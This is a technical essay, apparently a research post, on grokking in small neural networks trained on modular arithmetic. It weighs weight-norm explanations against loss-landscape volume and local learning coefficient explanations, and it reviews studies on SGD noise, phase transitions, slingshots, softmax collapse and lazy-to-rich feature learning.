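Weight decay can also change the shape of the loss around a trained network. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starts. After the networks had generalised, their LLC kept falling while the total curvature of the loss rose. They suggest that continued training with weight decay simplified the networks' internal representations but made the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. The rising curvature suggests that the networks were moving to regions of smaller volume, but the falling LLC suggests the opposite.

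### Does training sample from the posterior?

A noiseless optimiser that always found the lowest total loss would end at A for every dataset size, because the total loss includes the norm but not the volume. The volume term matters after training has settled only if something keeps moving the weights. In SGD, the random choice of examples at each step does this.

Mandt and colleagues analysed SGD with a constant learning rate. It first heads toward a minimum and then bounces around it, and over time its positions form a Gaussian cloud. The covariance Σ, which describes the cloud's spread, satisfies

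ΣH + HΣ = (ε/S)·C

where H is the curvature of the loss, ε is the learning rate, S is the batch size and C is the covariance of the noise from single examples. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles Σ, and doubling the batch size halves it. By adjusting these settings, Mandt and colleagues could make the cloud approximate the posterior around the minimum.

This result does not show that SGD chooses between algorithms as the posterior would, because it covers only a single minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Networks with surplus weights have many flat directions. The result also assumes the noise stays constant near the minimum. Moving from a memorising solution to a generalising one may require crossing a barrier in the loss, and Mandt and colleagues note that the time this takes typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

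Another problem is that SGD noise is stronger in steep directions, as Scherlis and Belrose point out. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the cloud would be wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep, like the posterior. In the extreme case where the noise covariance C is proportional to the Hessian H, the equation gives a cloud of the same width in all directions.

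If the noise did act like heat, with temperature T, then 1/T would take the place of n in the free energy at a fixed α. A temperature of 1/1,000 would favour solution B, and a temperature of 1/10,000 would favour solution A. Using larger batches could then change which solution training settles on, with the same dataset and weight decay.

Chen and colleagues found that training can fail to follow the posterior. Their posterior samples shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon as the dataset grew, but they never saw SGD move from one to the other. They say that transitions in the posterior and transitions during training are not necessarily connected, since a high barrier or a long distance may separate the solutions. In studying grokking, Cullen and colleagues therefore use the free energy to determine which solution has more posterior probability, and study training separately to find out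 when a network moves to it.

### Why small norms and large volumes often go together

In homogeneous networks, a small norm at a given margin is equivalent to a large margin at a given norm. A large margin leaves room to change the weights without causing errors, which guarantees a minimum volume.

Suppose that moving the weights by a distance r changes each logit by at most Gr. The gap between the right answer and any wrong answer then shrinks by at most 2Gr. If the margin is γ, every setting closer than

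r = γ/(2G)

still classifies all the training examples correctly. The solution therefore sits at the centre of a ball of working solutions, whose volume in N dimensions is proportional to (γ/2G)^N. In a network with 1,000 weights, doubling the margin without changing G multiplies this guaranteed volume by about 10³⁰¹.

The real region can be far larger than the ball, because the most sensitive direction limits the ball's radius in every direction. For example, one solution might tolerate a change of 0.1 in each of its 1,000 weights, while another tolerates only 0.05 in 100 of them but 1 in the other 900. The first solution's smallest tolerance is twice as large, so its guaranteed ball has about 10³⁰¹ times the volume. But the second solution's whole region, measured by multiplying the tolerances, has about 10⁸⁷⁰ times the volume of the first's. The constant G can also differ between circuits,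 so the circuit with the larger margin may not even have the larger ball.

Memorising circuits also connect norm and volume. In the published dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry use "larger basin" and "more efficient" to mean roughly the same thing. Dmitry describes memorising one example as a small circuit with an effective dimension of about one, meaning that only about one weight has to be right. The LLC is half the effective dimension, so memorising D examples would give an LLC of about D/2.

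A generalising circuit's local learning coefficient (LLC), λ_G, wouldn't need to rise with the number of examples, D. If a memorising circuit's LLC is roughly D/2, the generalising circuit has the lower LLC once D exceeds 2λ_G. Varma and colleagues' argument has the same form, with squared norm in place of the LLC. Both accounts therefore predict a critical dataset size, so observing one is weak evidence for either over the other, although they would usually predict different sizes.

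### Where norm and volume part

The norm can distinguish between solutions with the same LLC. In the two-weight network that must satisfy uv = 1, the equivalent settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an LLC of ½, but their squared norms are 2 and about 100, so weight decay moves the network from the second towards the first. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged.

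A linear classifier shows how norm and volume can favor different functions. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total to pick one of two classes. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change its answers, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Each direction is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Every training example rules out half of the sphere, and the directions that classify all the examples correctly form the version space.

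If all the inputs have length 1, a direction's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary plane. The direction with the largest margin is therefore the centre of the largest ball that fits between the boundaries. It also needs the smallest norm to reach a given margin. Sampling by volume instead gives a random point in the version space. A Bayes point machine, a learning method based on the same geometry, estimates the version space's centre of mass, which approximates a majority vote among all the working classifiers.

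With three weights, the version space can be a long, thin triangle on the sphere. If the triangle is 10 small units long and 2 wide at its base, the centre of the largest circle inside it lies 0.9 units from the base. The triangle's centre of mass is 3.3 units from the base, because much of the area lies in the narrow part where the largest circle doesn't fit.

In high dimensions, a typical point can be far from both centres. Take a classifier with 100 weights and 100 training examples, each of which requires a different weight to be positive. The largest possible margin is 0.1, reached when all the weights are equal. By symmetry, the centre of mass lies in the same direction. A random point in the version space has an average margin of only about 0.00125, because at least one of its weights is usually close to zero. It would need about 80 times the norm to reach a margin of 0.1.

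If the true classifier is itself a random point in the version space, the central solution also makes fewer errors on new inputs than a typical one. It disagrees with a random solution on about 21% of inputs pointing in random directions, while two random solutions disagree with each other on about 28%. The same geometry may partly explain why gradient descent outperformed typical solutions in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, although their binary networks were much more complicated.

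### Could the decay experiment have detected a volume term?

Varma and colleagues found that the dataset size at which networks ungrok was almost independent of decay strength on modular addition and most other tasks. If a large volume term had also contributed, this size should have changed with decay strength. In the invented example, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the flip from about 9,100 examples to about 650.

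Varma and colleagues' circuits differ from the invented solutions because the memorising circuit's norm grows with the dataset. But a volume term would still shift the threshold. With a fixed α, the memorising and generalising solutions have equal free energy when

norm²_M − norm²_G = 2(λ_G − λ_M)·(log n)/(nα)

If the LLCs are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the threshold lies where the norms are equal, however strong the decay. If the LLCs differ, the threshold lies elsewhere, and stronger decay generally moves it closer to the point of equal norms. A threshold that does not move when the decay strength changes would therefore be evidence against a large difference in volume, provided that training sampled from the posterior.

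But these networks didn't train in a way that resembles sampling. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so there was no noise from random batches. An adaptive optimiser can cause sudden spikes in the loss even on the full batch, but they report that most of their runs had none. So the experiment mostly couldn't detect a volume effect that depends on noise.

The ungrokking experiment was also a poor test of whether volume influences which solution training reaches from a random start, because every run began with a network that had already generalised. The result therefore counts against volume determining the outcome of settled, noise-free training, but it is little evidence about training with small batches, and it doesn't show that the norm matters more than volume when there is noise. A better test would repeat the experiment with several batch sizes and check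 whether the threshold starts to depend on decay strength as the noise increases.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The most direct test is to vary the noise in training. In the norm account's simplest form, noise doesn't affect which solution has the lowest total loss, although it may help a network reach that solution. In the volume account, more noise should favour a lower LLC. Lau and colleagues observed this pattern in an image classifier, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) were all associated with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most runs ended with a training loss near zero.

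Changing the noise can have the same effect as changing the weight decay. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that in linear regression a large learning rate regularises the model. If the rate is too large, the best weight decay is negative, because it offsets the excess regularisation. Weight decay also adds noise to SGD. An experimenter who varies the batch size or learning rate therefore has to measure the norm as well, to rule it out as the cause of any change in the results.

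The evidence from modular addition is mixed. Dmitry reports that in experiments with Nina Rimsky, small learning rates made networks more likely to get stuck memorising, even with a matching increase in training time. He suggests that a large learning rate acts like a higher temperature in the steep regions around memorising solutions, driving the network out of them. But Tian found that near the boundary, networks generalised at small learning rates and memorised at a larger one.

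The choice of optimiser raises a similar conflict. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than SGD because they partly undo the advantage that the architecture gives to simple functions. But in Dmitry's experiments on modular addition, Adam generalised significantly better than SGD.

Fixing the norm removes the pull toward zero, but efficiency still matters because, at equal norm, the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so has a lower training loss. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss how a network could still get stuck. If its weights must stay on a sphere, strengthening a new generalising circuit means weakening the memorising one, which may at first raise the loss more than strengthening the new circuit lowers it. Dmitry is unsure how often this would happen in realistic networks. The volume account compares how much of the sphere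 each kind of solution fills, so it still predicts which kind is preferred when their losses are equal.

The rank of the weight matrices, meaning the number of independent patterns they use, is a weaker test. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay lowered the rank, but that too much decay shrank the weights to almost nothing. The norm account easily explains the lower rank. When two weight matrices are multiplied, a pattern of strength s needs a squared norm of at least 2s, so weight decay favours a few strong patterns over many weak ones, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' two-class classifier.

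Lower rank can also mean a lower LLC. For example, a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and one linear hidden unit has 20 weights. If the task requires the hidden unit, these weights can change the function in 19 independent ways, and the LLC is 9.5. If the correct output is always zero, the loss stays low whenever either the ten incoming or the ten outgoing weights are close to zero, and the LLC at the all-zero setting is 5. A fall in rank therefore fits both the norm and volume accounts, unless it comes from more noise while the norm stays the same.

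| Change | Norm account | Volume account |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Faster transition, but the same critical dataset size if both circuits' norms scale alike | Critical size moves toward the point where the norms are equal |
| More noise or smaller batches | Same favoured solution, though training may reach it sooner or later | Solutions with a lower LLC become more likely |
| Fixed norm | Larger margins favoured through lower loss, with no preference at equal loss | Solutions that fill more of the sphere favoured, even at equal loss |
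| No weight decay | No preference from a penalty, only a slow drift toward larger margins | Preference remains if training is noisy or the random start matters |
| More training examples | Memorising needs a larger norm, so generalising wins above a critical size | Memorising solutions lose volume, so generalising wins above a critical size |
| Rank of the weights | Falls with stronger decay | Falls with more noise, even at the same norm |

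## Which solution has more volume in networks that grok?

During grokking, a network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one while its training loss stays very low. If training favours solutions with more volume, generalising solutions should fill more of weight space than memorising ones at the same loss. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared the two volumes in a transformer.

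### Entropy in a small transformer

The group used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer architecture, but reduced the modulus to 67 and trained on half of the 4,489 number pairs. The three tasks were x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y, all modulo 67. Trained with full-batch AdamW and a weight decay of 1, the network grokked on x + y and, after a longer delay, on x² + y. It never generalised on x³ + xy² + y.

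They then estimated the Boltzmann entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, using the version of Wang–Landau sampling that Yang and colleagues had applied to larger networks. This version uses the slope of the current entropy estimate to push the weights towards combinations they have visited less. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no slope, so the group used a smoothed measure. For each test pair, they subtracted the highest wrong logit from the right one, multiplied the difference by seven and converted it to a number between 0 and 1. Estimating the addition landscape took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU hours.

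On both tasks that the network could learn, typical solutions with low training loss generalised. When the network was trained with AdamW, its training loss fell a long way while test accuracy stayed low, and accuracy climbed towards the typical value only afterwards. At the same training loss, typical solutions were therefore far more accurate than the AdamW-trained network. This gap was much larger than the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues had found on other tasks. On x³ + xy² + y, which the network couldn't learn, typical solutions didn't generalise either, although some sampled settings reached about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

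These measurements support the claim that most low-loss solutions generalise, at least on learnable tasks with plenty of data. They count against the stronger claim that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, because AdamW first reached memorising solutions, which fill a tiny share of the low-loss volume. Zhang and colleagues compare fitting the training data to cooling a liquid too fast for its molecules to form a crystal. The liquid hardens into glass, a disordered solid that then relaxes very slowly towards a more stable state, and they compare grokking to this slow relaxation.

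Half the table is a large training set for addition, since one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from 12% of a larger table. The norm account and the volume account therefore both predict generalisation at 50%. Smaller training sets would be a sharper test. If volume decides the outcome, typical solutions should stop generalising near the dataset size at which trained networks ungrok.

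### How limits on the weights affect the comparison

Zhang and colleagues kept the total volume finite by restricting each layer's weights to a fixed range, wide enough to cover the values that normal training usually reaches. Together these ranges form a high-dimensional box, and nearly all of its volume lies close to a single norm. For example, if 200,000 weights can each take any value between −0.2 and 0.2, a random setting almost always has a norm near 52. Shrinking the box until the typical norm is 30 would reduce its volume by about 47,000 orders of magnitude. Small weights therefore probably don't explain the large volume of the typical generalising solutions. The chosen ranges may explain some of it, since widening one layer's range adds most volume to solutions that leave that layer's weights free.

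In other measurements, the group dropped these ranges and rescaled the weights to a norm of exactly 30 after every update. They chose 30 because it lies in the "Goldilocks zone", the range of norms where Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had found that networks generalise and that fixing the norm can prevent grokking. At this norm, AdamW learned addition without weight decay and with hardly any delay, in networks of three widths. Its accuracy stayed just below that of typical solutions as the training loss fell.

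At equal norm and equal loss, typical solutions still generalised, as the volume account predicts. But the group had picked a norm at which training was already known to generalise, and at that norm the sampler never reached strongly memorising solutions. On the efficiency account, an inefficient circuit can't produce large enough logits from a small norm to bring the loss down, so fixing the norm at 30 may itself exclude memorising. The result therefore doesn't show that volume alone favours generalising. Showing that would take measurements at several norms, including some at which networks can memorise, with the two kinds of solution compared at the same loss.

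### WanD, an optimiser based on entropy

Zhang and colleagues also turned their sampler into an optimiser, WanD. An optimiser can't use test accuracy, so WanD estimates the entropy S as a function of the training loss L alone. It updates each weight θ according to

acceleration of θ = −(dS / d log L) × (∂ log L / ∂θ) + noise − friction × velocity

Far more weight settings have a high loss than a low one, so S normally rises with the loss and the first term pushes the network towards lower loss. The noise keeps the weights moving among settings with similar losses, so they can reach the kind of solution that fills most of the volume at that loss.

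On addition, networks trained with WanD and AdamW at the same learning rate both generalised after about 2,000 steps, but with WanD, test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy. WanD had no weight decay, and the weight norm kept growing until it reached about 175, nearly six times the value at which the group had fixed it earlier. Generalisation therefore doesn't require a penalty on large weights, a falling norm or a norm in the Goldilocks zone.

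The result is weaker evidence against Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency. A norm of 175 spread over roughly 200,000 weights means a typical weight of about 0.4. Random noise could produce weights of that size even where they barely affect the output. The norm of the whole network would then be a poor guide to the norm of the circuit that does the addition, and that circuit could still be more efficient than a memorising one. Removing the weights that don't matter and measuring the rest would help settle this. Zhang and colleagues prefer to define efficiency by entropy. A circuit that uses few neurons leaves the other weights free to vary, so it has a large volume whatever values those weights take.

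WanD is still a prototype. The group tested it only on arithmetic, and it was sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalisation. To reduce the instability, they blended its updates with AdamW's, giving WanD a share of (2A − 1)², where A is the test accuracy. On x² + y, the blend generalised almost three times as fast as AdamW, but the comparison isn't fair because ordinary training has no access to test accuracy. It's also unclear whether WanD works because of the entropy estimate or just because of the noise. Adding the same noise to ordinary gradient descent would help to show which.

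### The LLC during grokking

The entropy landscape describes all the solutions with a given loss and accuracy. Cullen and colleagues instead tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of individual networks during training. Their network had 1,024 hidden units that square their input. They trained it on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, in batches of 128 examples.

Averaged over 100 random starts, the LLC rose to a peak while the network was memorising, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. The group estimated the LLC from the training data alone, without using the answers to unseen pairs. They saw similar curves with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Higher learning rates went with lower peaks and shorter delays. This fits the idea that noise steers training away from solutions with a high LLC, although a higher learning rate also speeds up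 training as a whole.

An earlier hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), estimated the LLC for one-layer networks on this task, using the method of Lau and colleagues. One objection raised in the discussion of the results was that the LLC curve didn't show where generalisation began. The LLC rose more steeply around that time, but the falling training loss could have explained this. The objection applies less to Cullen and colleagues' results, because there the LLC fell after training accuracy had levelled off.

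All the runs in Cullen and colleagues' main experiment used weight decay, so the norm could change along with the LLC, but the decay was very weak. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.00001, plain SGD or AdamW would shrink a weight that nothing else was changing by less than 0.1% over 100,000 epochs. Adam with the penalty inside the loss could shrink it much more, because Adam enlarges small gradients. The gradient of the loss also changes the norm. Measuring both the norm and the LLC, in runs with and without decay, would show whether the LLC can fall without a change in the norm.

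### Do the formulas favour the generalising solution?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, which can be used to test the claim that generalising solutions are simpler. Around a smooth set of solutions, the LLC is half the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the network's outputs. With modulus p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Because the unit squares its input, doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by four leaves the outputs unchanged. This rescaling removes one of the unit's 3p independent changes, so K units give an LLC of ½K(3p − 1).

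For the memorising solution, the group assumed that the first layer stays at its random starting values while the output weights fit the data, so only changes to the output weights count towards the LLC. The LLC then lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, depending on how many of the hidden units' responses are independent of one another.

| Solution | Formula | LLC for p = 53 and K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
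| Memorising, lower limit | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper limit | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all units distinct | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 distinct units | ½ × 343 × (3p − 1) | 27,097 |

The upper limit for memorising applies here. A hidden unit adds a number for a to a number for b and squares the total, and sums of such squares can produce any function of the pair (a, b). Random units therefore remain independent as long as they don't outnumber the training examples, and here there are 1,024 units and 1,123 examples.

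By these formulas, the generalising solution has an LLC of 80,896, about three times that of the memorising one, whereas the volume account requires it to have the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues call 80,896 a reference value and note that it can be too high if several units do the same job. With at most 343 distinct units, the generalising solution would have the lower LLC.

It isn't clear that trained networks have so few distinct units. Mohamadi and colleagues' hand-built network for this task uses 8p units, or 424 for p = 53, which gives an LLC of 33,496. That could overstate the true value, because the formula assumes the units have no special relation to one another, whereas Fourier waves follow a regular pattern. Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC rose in proportion to width, although networks of every width generalised. They conclude that a wide network isn't just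 a small solution with spare units added. The LLC would rise this way if the distinct units made up a fixed fraction of the width, below a third, but not if their number stayed the same.

The comparison is also uneven, because it holds the first layer fixed only for the memorising solution. The training loss depends on only 1,123 × 53 = 59,519 outputs. At any smooth solution that fits them all exactly, whether it memorises or generalises, the LLC can't exceed half that number, about 29,760. If all the weights can move, a memorising solution should have an LLC between roughly 27,136 and 29,760. A generalising solution's LLC could be well below the limit if its structure is regular enough. The generalising solution therefore no longer looks three times as complex, but the formulas still don't prove that it is simpler.

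We can't use the measured values to choose between these counts. When the group changed how tightly the sampler stays near the trained weights, the estimates for a single network varied by orders of magnitude. Their estimator multiplies the average rise in loss during sampling by 30, so an LLC of 27,136 would require the mean loss to rise by about 900, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a loss below 1. Comparisons between estimates made with the same settings are more trustworthy, so the fall in the LLC during grokking is better evidence than any of the absolute numbers.

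### Is there a barrier between memorising and generalising?

Even if the generalising solutions have more volume, a barrier could keep the network from reaching them. In a first-order phase transition in physics, such as water freezing, two states are each stable against small disturbances, and the system has to pass through less favourable states to move between them.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is a first-order phase transition. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rubin's team trained two-layer networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, using gradient descent with added noise. The memorising and generalising states were at different minima of the free energy, so a network had to cross a barrier to move from one to the other.

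Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier in their transformers. At low training loss, entropy didn't dip between the memorising and generalising solutions, and the accuracy of typical solutions changed continuously with the loss. They conclude that grokking isn't a first-order transition, and suggest that Rubin and colleagues got a different result because they used different networks and data.

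The two groups also measured different quantities. Free energy can include a penalty on the norm, but Zhang and colleagues counted every setting within their ranges equally. A penalty can create a barrier by itself, as weight decay does in Varma and colleagues' toy model with κ = 4.

A plot against only loss and accuracy can also hide a barrier. Suppose a ridge of high loss separates two valleys, with accuracies from 0 to 60% in one and from 40 to 100% in the other. Their combined volume could rise smoothly as accuracy goes from 0 to 100%, even though every path between the valleys crosses the ridge. Zhang and colleagues' training runs are more direct evidence that a network can move between the two solutions, since AdamW took it from memorising to generalising at low training loss, but they don't show how wide that route is.

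Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a transition as the share of the table in the training set increases. A true phase transition becomes sharper in larger systems, while a gradual change stays gradual. They treated the modulus p as the size of the system and trained two-layer transformers on addition for 40,000 steps, using 13 primes, ten training fractions and 50 random starts for each combination. For each network, they computed a number m that is high when most of the variation in its internal activity lies along five main directions. They then compared the runs through

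U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over random starts. U is 2/3 when all runs agree, and it can turn negative when a few runs differ greatly from the rest. In a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, and near 0.42 in a closer study with primes up to 397. The variation of m between runs also kept growing with p, which fits a phase transition better than the one gradual alternative that Bi and colleagues tested.

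Whether the transition is first-order remains open. U became negative for the two largest primes, which is one sign of a first-order transition. But the runs didn't separate into two groups, which they should have done if memorising and generalising states coexisted.

| Study | What the study examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Free energy of two-layer networks that imitate a teacher | Two minima with a barrier, so first-order |
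| Zhang and colleagues | Volume at each loss and accuracy, for one training set size | No barrier, so not first-order |
| Bi and colleagues | Internal activity late in training, for many moduli and training fractions | A transition, but of unknown order |

Bi and colleagues' boundary is hard to reconcile with Tian's results. It stayed near 40% of the table as p increased, while in Tian's theory and experiments the share needed to generalise falls roughly as (log p)/p. Varma and colleagues' networks could also generalise from far less than 40%, but some needed millions of epochs. Bi and colleagues trained for at most 40,000 steps, so the boundary may depend on how fast networks learn as well as on which solution they favour.

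### Can random motion explain the delay?

If no barrier separates the small memorising region from the large generalising one, the delay before generalisation could be the time a network needs to wander from one to the other. *Grokking 'grokking'* (Millidge, 2022) suggested that SGD performs a random walk over the parameter settings that fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues objected that their network made steady progress towards the Fourier circuit during the delay, which a random walk wouldn't produce.

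In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2025) developed the random walk into a thermodynamic account. While the network fits its data, the gradient moves it in a consistent direction, so the distance it travels grows in proportion to time, t. Once the loss reaches zero, only noise moves it, and the distance grows as √t. If the two distances are about equal, the number of steps needed to generalise is about the square of the number needed to memorise. This matches the best-known run by Power and colleagues, which took about 1,000 steps to memorise and a million to generalise.

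The squaring rule doesn't hold elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues' network finished its memorising phase after about 1,400 epochs, so by this rule it should have taken about two million epochs to generalise, but it took about 10,000. The rule also depends on the unit of time, because switching from steps to epochs divides the memorising time by a constant but divides its square by the square of that constant.

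Kozyrev also offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. If each additional example removes the same fraction of the remaining solutions, the entropy of the region where the network starts its random walk falls linearly, and the time to leave that region falls exponentially. Power and colleagues found a roughly exponential relation on their permutation table. But Kozyrev attributes the delay to an entropy barrier, which Zhang and colleagues didn't find, and he reports no experiments.

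The model also assumes noise of constant strength. SGD noise arises because different examples give different gradients. With squared error, every example's gradient is zero once the network fits all the examples exactly, so the noise disappears just where the random walk is supposed to begin. With cross-entropy, the noise only weakens as the loss falls.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the barrier is in the loss itself. They studied a small three-layer linear network with two features to learn. In such a network, the weight decay penalty on a feature of strength s is proportional to s^(2/3), which rises very steeply just above zero. The prediction error falls more slowly there, so as a feature grows from zero, the total loss rises slightly before it falls.

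Starting from a state in which it had learned only one feature, the network took about 5,500 epochs to escape and learn the other. From a random start, it learned both in about ten epochs. Across different learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time grew almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as expected from the physics of noise-driven escape. Batch size was fixed in this test, so only the dependence on learning rate has direct support.

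This experiment shows that noise can end a long delay, but the delay differs from grokking on modular addition. Ersoy and Wiesner had to trap the network deliberately, and the network had no memorising solution. Even with only 25 training examples, the training error stayed on a plateau until the network escaped, then fell together with the test error. Weight decay created the trap in this network, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' experiments reducing weight decay delayed grokking.

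Full-batch training is the greatest difficulty for all these noise-based explanations. Nanda and colleagues, Varma and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used the whole training set at every step, and their networks still grokked. Cullen and colleagues describe full-batch training as the zero-temperature limit, where Ersoy and Wiesner's theory predicts that a trapped network never escapes.

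The same difficulty affects the glass analogy, since a real glass relaxes through the thermal motion of its molecules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their networks move slowly because gradients are very small at low training loss. That could explain the slow pace, but not why the network moves towards the region with more volume. Their AdamW runs with a free norm had no batch noise and used a weight decay of 1. The small remaining gradient, weight decay or both therefore most likely moved those networks from memorising to generalising, even though the generalising solutions also had more volume.

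## Why do some networks grok without weight decay or at high norm?

Without weight decay, only the small remaining gradient can move a network from memorising to generalising, yet several groups have reported that networks still grok, sometimes while their norm rises. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed, but the causal relationship as unclear.

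Like the WanD runs, these results show that grokking requires neither a penalty on large weights nor a falling norm. They don't contradict Varma and colleagues' central claim, that the generalising circuit needs less norm than the memorising circuit to produce the same output. Testing that claim requires comparing the two circuits at equal output, which a plot of total norm over time doesn't do, because the outputs usually grow as well.

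### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) studied a run much like the one Power and colleagues did without weight decay. They trained a two-layer transformer with Adam on modular division. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

Meanwhile, the norm of the last layer went through cycles. In each cycle, it first grew rapidly while the network's internal features barely changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, the norm levelled off and the features changed quickly. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot. In their runs without weight decay, grokking almost always happened at the onset of a slingshot.

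They suspect the cause lies in how Adam scales its steps. Like AdamW, Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so its steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny, which can make training unstable where the loss is sharply curved. A small constant added to the denominator, ε, limits this effect. As ε increased, slingshots became rarer and grokking came later. At the largest value, 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and didn't generalise within 500,000 steps.

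This test doesn't isolate slingshots, because a larger ε also slows training. If a gradient is typically about 10⁻⁶ in size, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes Adam's step about 11 times smaller. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that too large an ε could stop grokking in some of their runs. They also point out that Nanda and colleagues showed that networks can grok without slingshots.

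Thilak and colleagues reached similar accuracy without clear slingshots by using weight decay, which worked much faster, or by fixing the norm of the last layer's weights and inputs. They suggest that preventing uncontrolled norm growth may matter most for generalisation. This fits the efficiency account, since a network whose norm can't grow has to produce larger logits from the same norm to reduce its loss.

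### When the softmax stops working

Prieto and colleagues offer a different explanation for why most networks seem to need weight decay, based on rounding in the softmax. To compute the right answer's probability, the softmax divides the exponential of that answer's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In the usual 32-bit format, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it unchanged. Once the right logit exceeds every other logit by about 17, the wrong answers' exponentials can be too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit upward. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

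They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On training sets of intermediate size, accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise but stopped when the softmax collapsed. A 64-bit softmax, which can represent gaps of up to about 37, collapsed later and let accuracy rise further. On smaller training sets, the collapse came before the network had made any progress. They also removed the gradient for the right answers at epoch 6,000 in a network that was generalising normally, and its progress stopped in much the same way.

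To prevent the collapse, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

They call the result StableMax. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and each of the 112 wrong answers has a logit of −10, the loss is about 0.0000002 with softmax but 0.66 with StableMax, so StableMax leaves the network with a substantial error to reduce. Trained on 40% of the table with StableMax, the network grokked without weight decay, whereas it had stayed at chance with softmax. Its norm rose substantially as it generalised, and its output weights were concentrated on a few Fourier waves, although Prieto and colleagues call this last result very superficial.

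The logits become so large because, after the network has fitted its training data, the gradient points more and more in the direction that scales up the existing weights. The group designed an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes this part of the gradient:

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ

Here θ is the vector of all the weights and g is the gradient. With this change, networks generalised without weight decay and without first overfitting. A transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

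This result fits the efficiency account well. A small ⊥Grad step is at right angles to the weights and barely changes their norm, so the network can't lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. To lower its loss further, a homogeneous network that already classifies its training data correctly has to produce larger margins from almost the same norm. ⊥Grad therefore favours efficient circuits without any weight decay.

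Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly serves to prevent this scaling and the numerical errors it causes. That could explain why weight decay starts grokking, but it doesn't readily explain ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising. Keeping the softmax accurate wouldn't cause that reversal, whereas a preference for the more efficient circuit could.

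### From fixed features to learned ones

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues found grokking that neither slingshots nor softmax collapse could have caused. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network generalised late, and its norm rose during training.

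They argue that the network starts in a "lazy" regime, where it fits the data by combining the features it had at the start, as in the early phase of Lyu and colleagues' theorem. It generalises later, when it learns better features. In one of their tasks, the network learns the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. It needs on the order of D² examples with its starting features, but only about D with learned features. Grokking can happen at training set sizes between these two.

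Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a larger multiplier, the weights need to move less to fit the data, so the features change more slowly. Reducing the multiplier removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. It also removed the delay, with no change to the starting norm, in the image classifier from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which had unusually large starting weights. The 2025 position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point and lists other ways to remove the delay, including larger target values and smaller inputs. Large starting weights can therefore delay generalisation by slowing feature learning, even if good solutions exist at the same norm.

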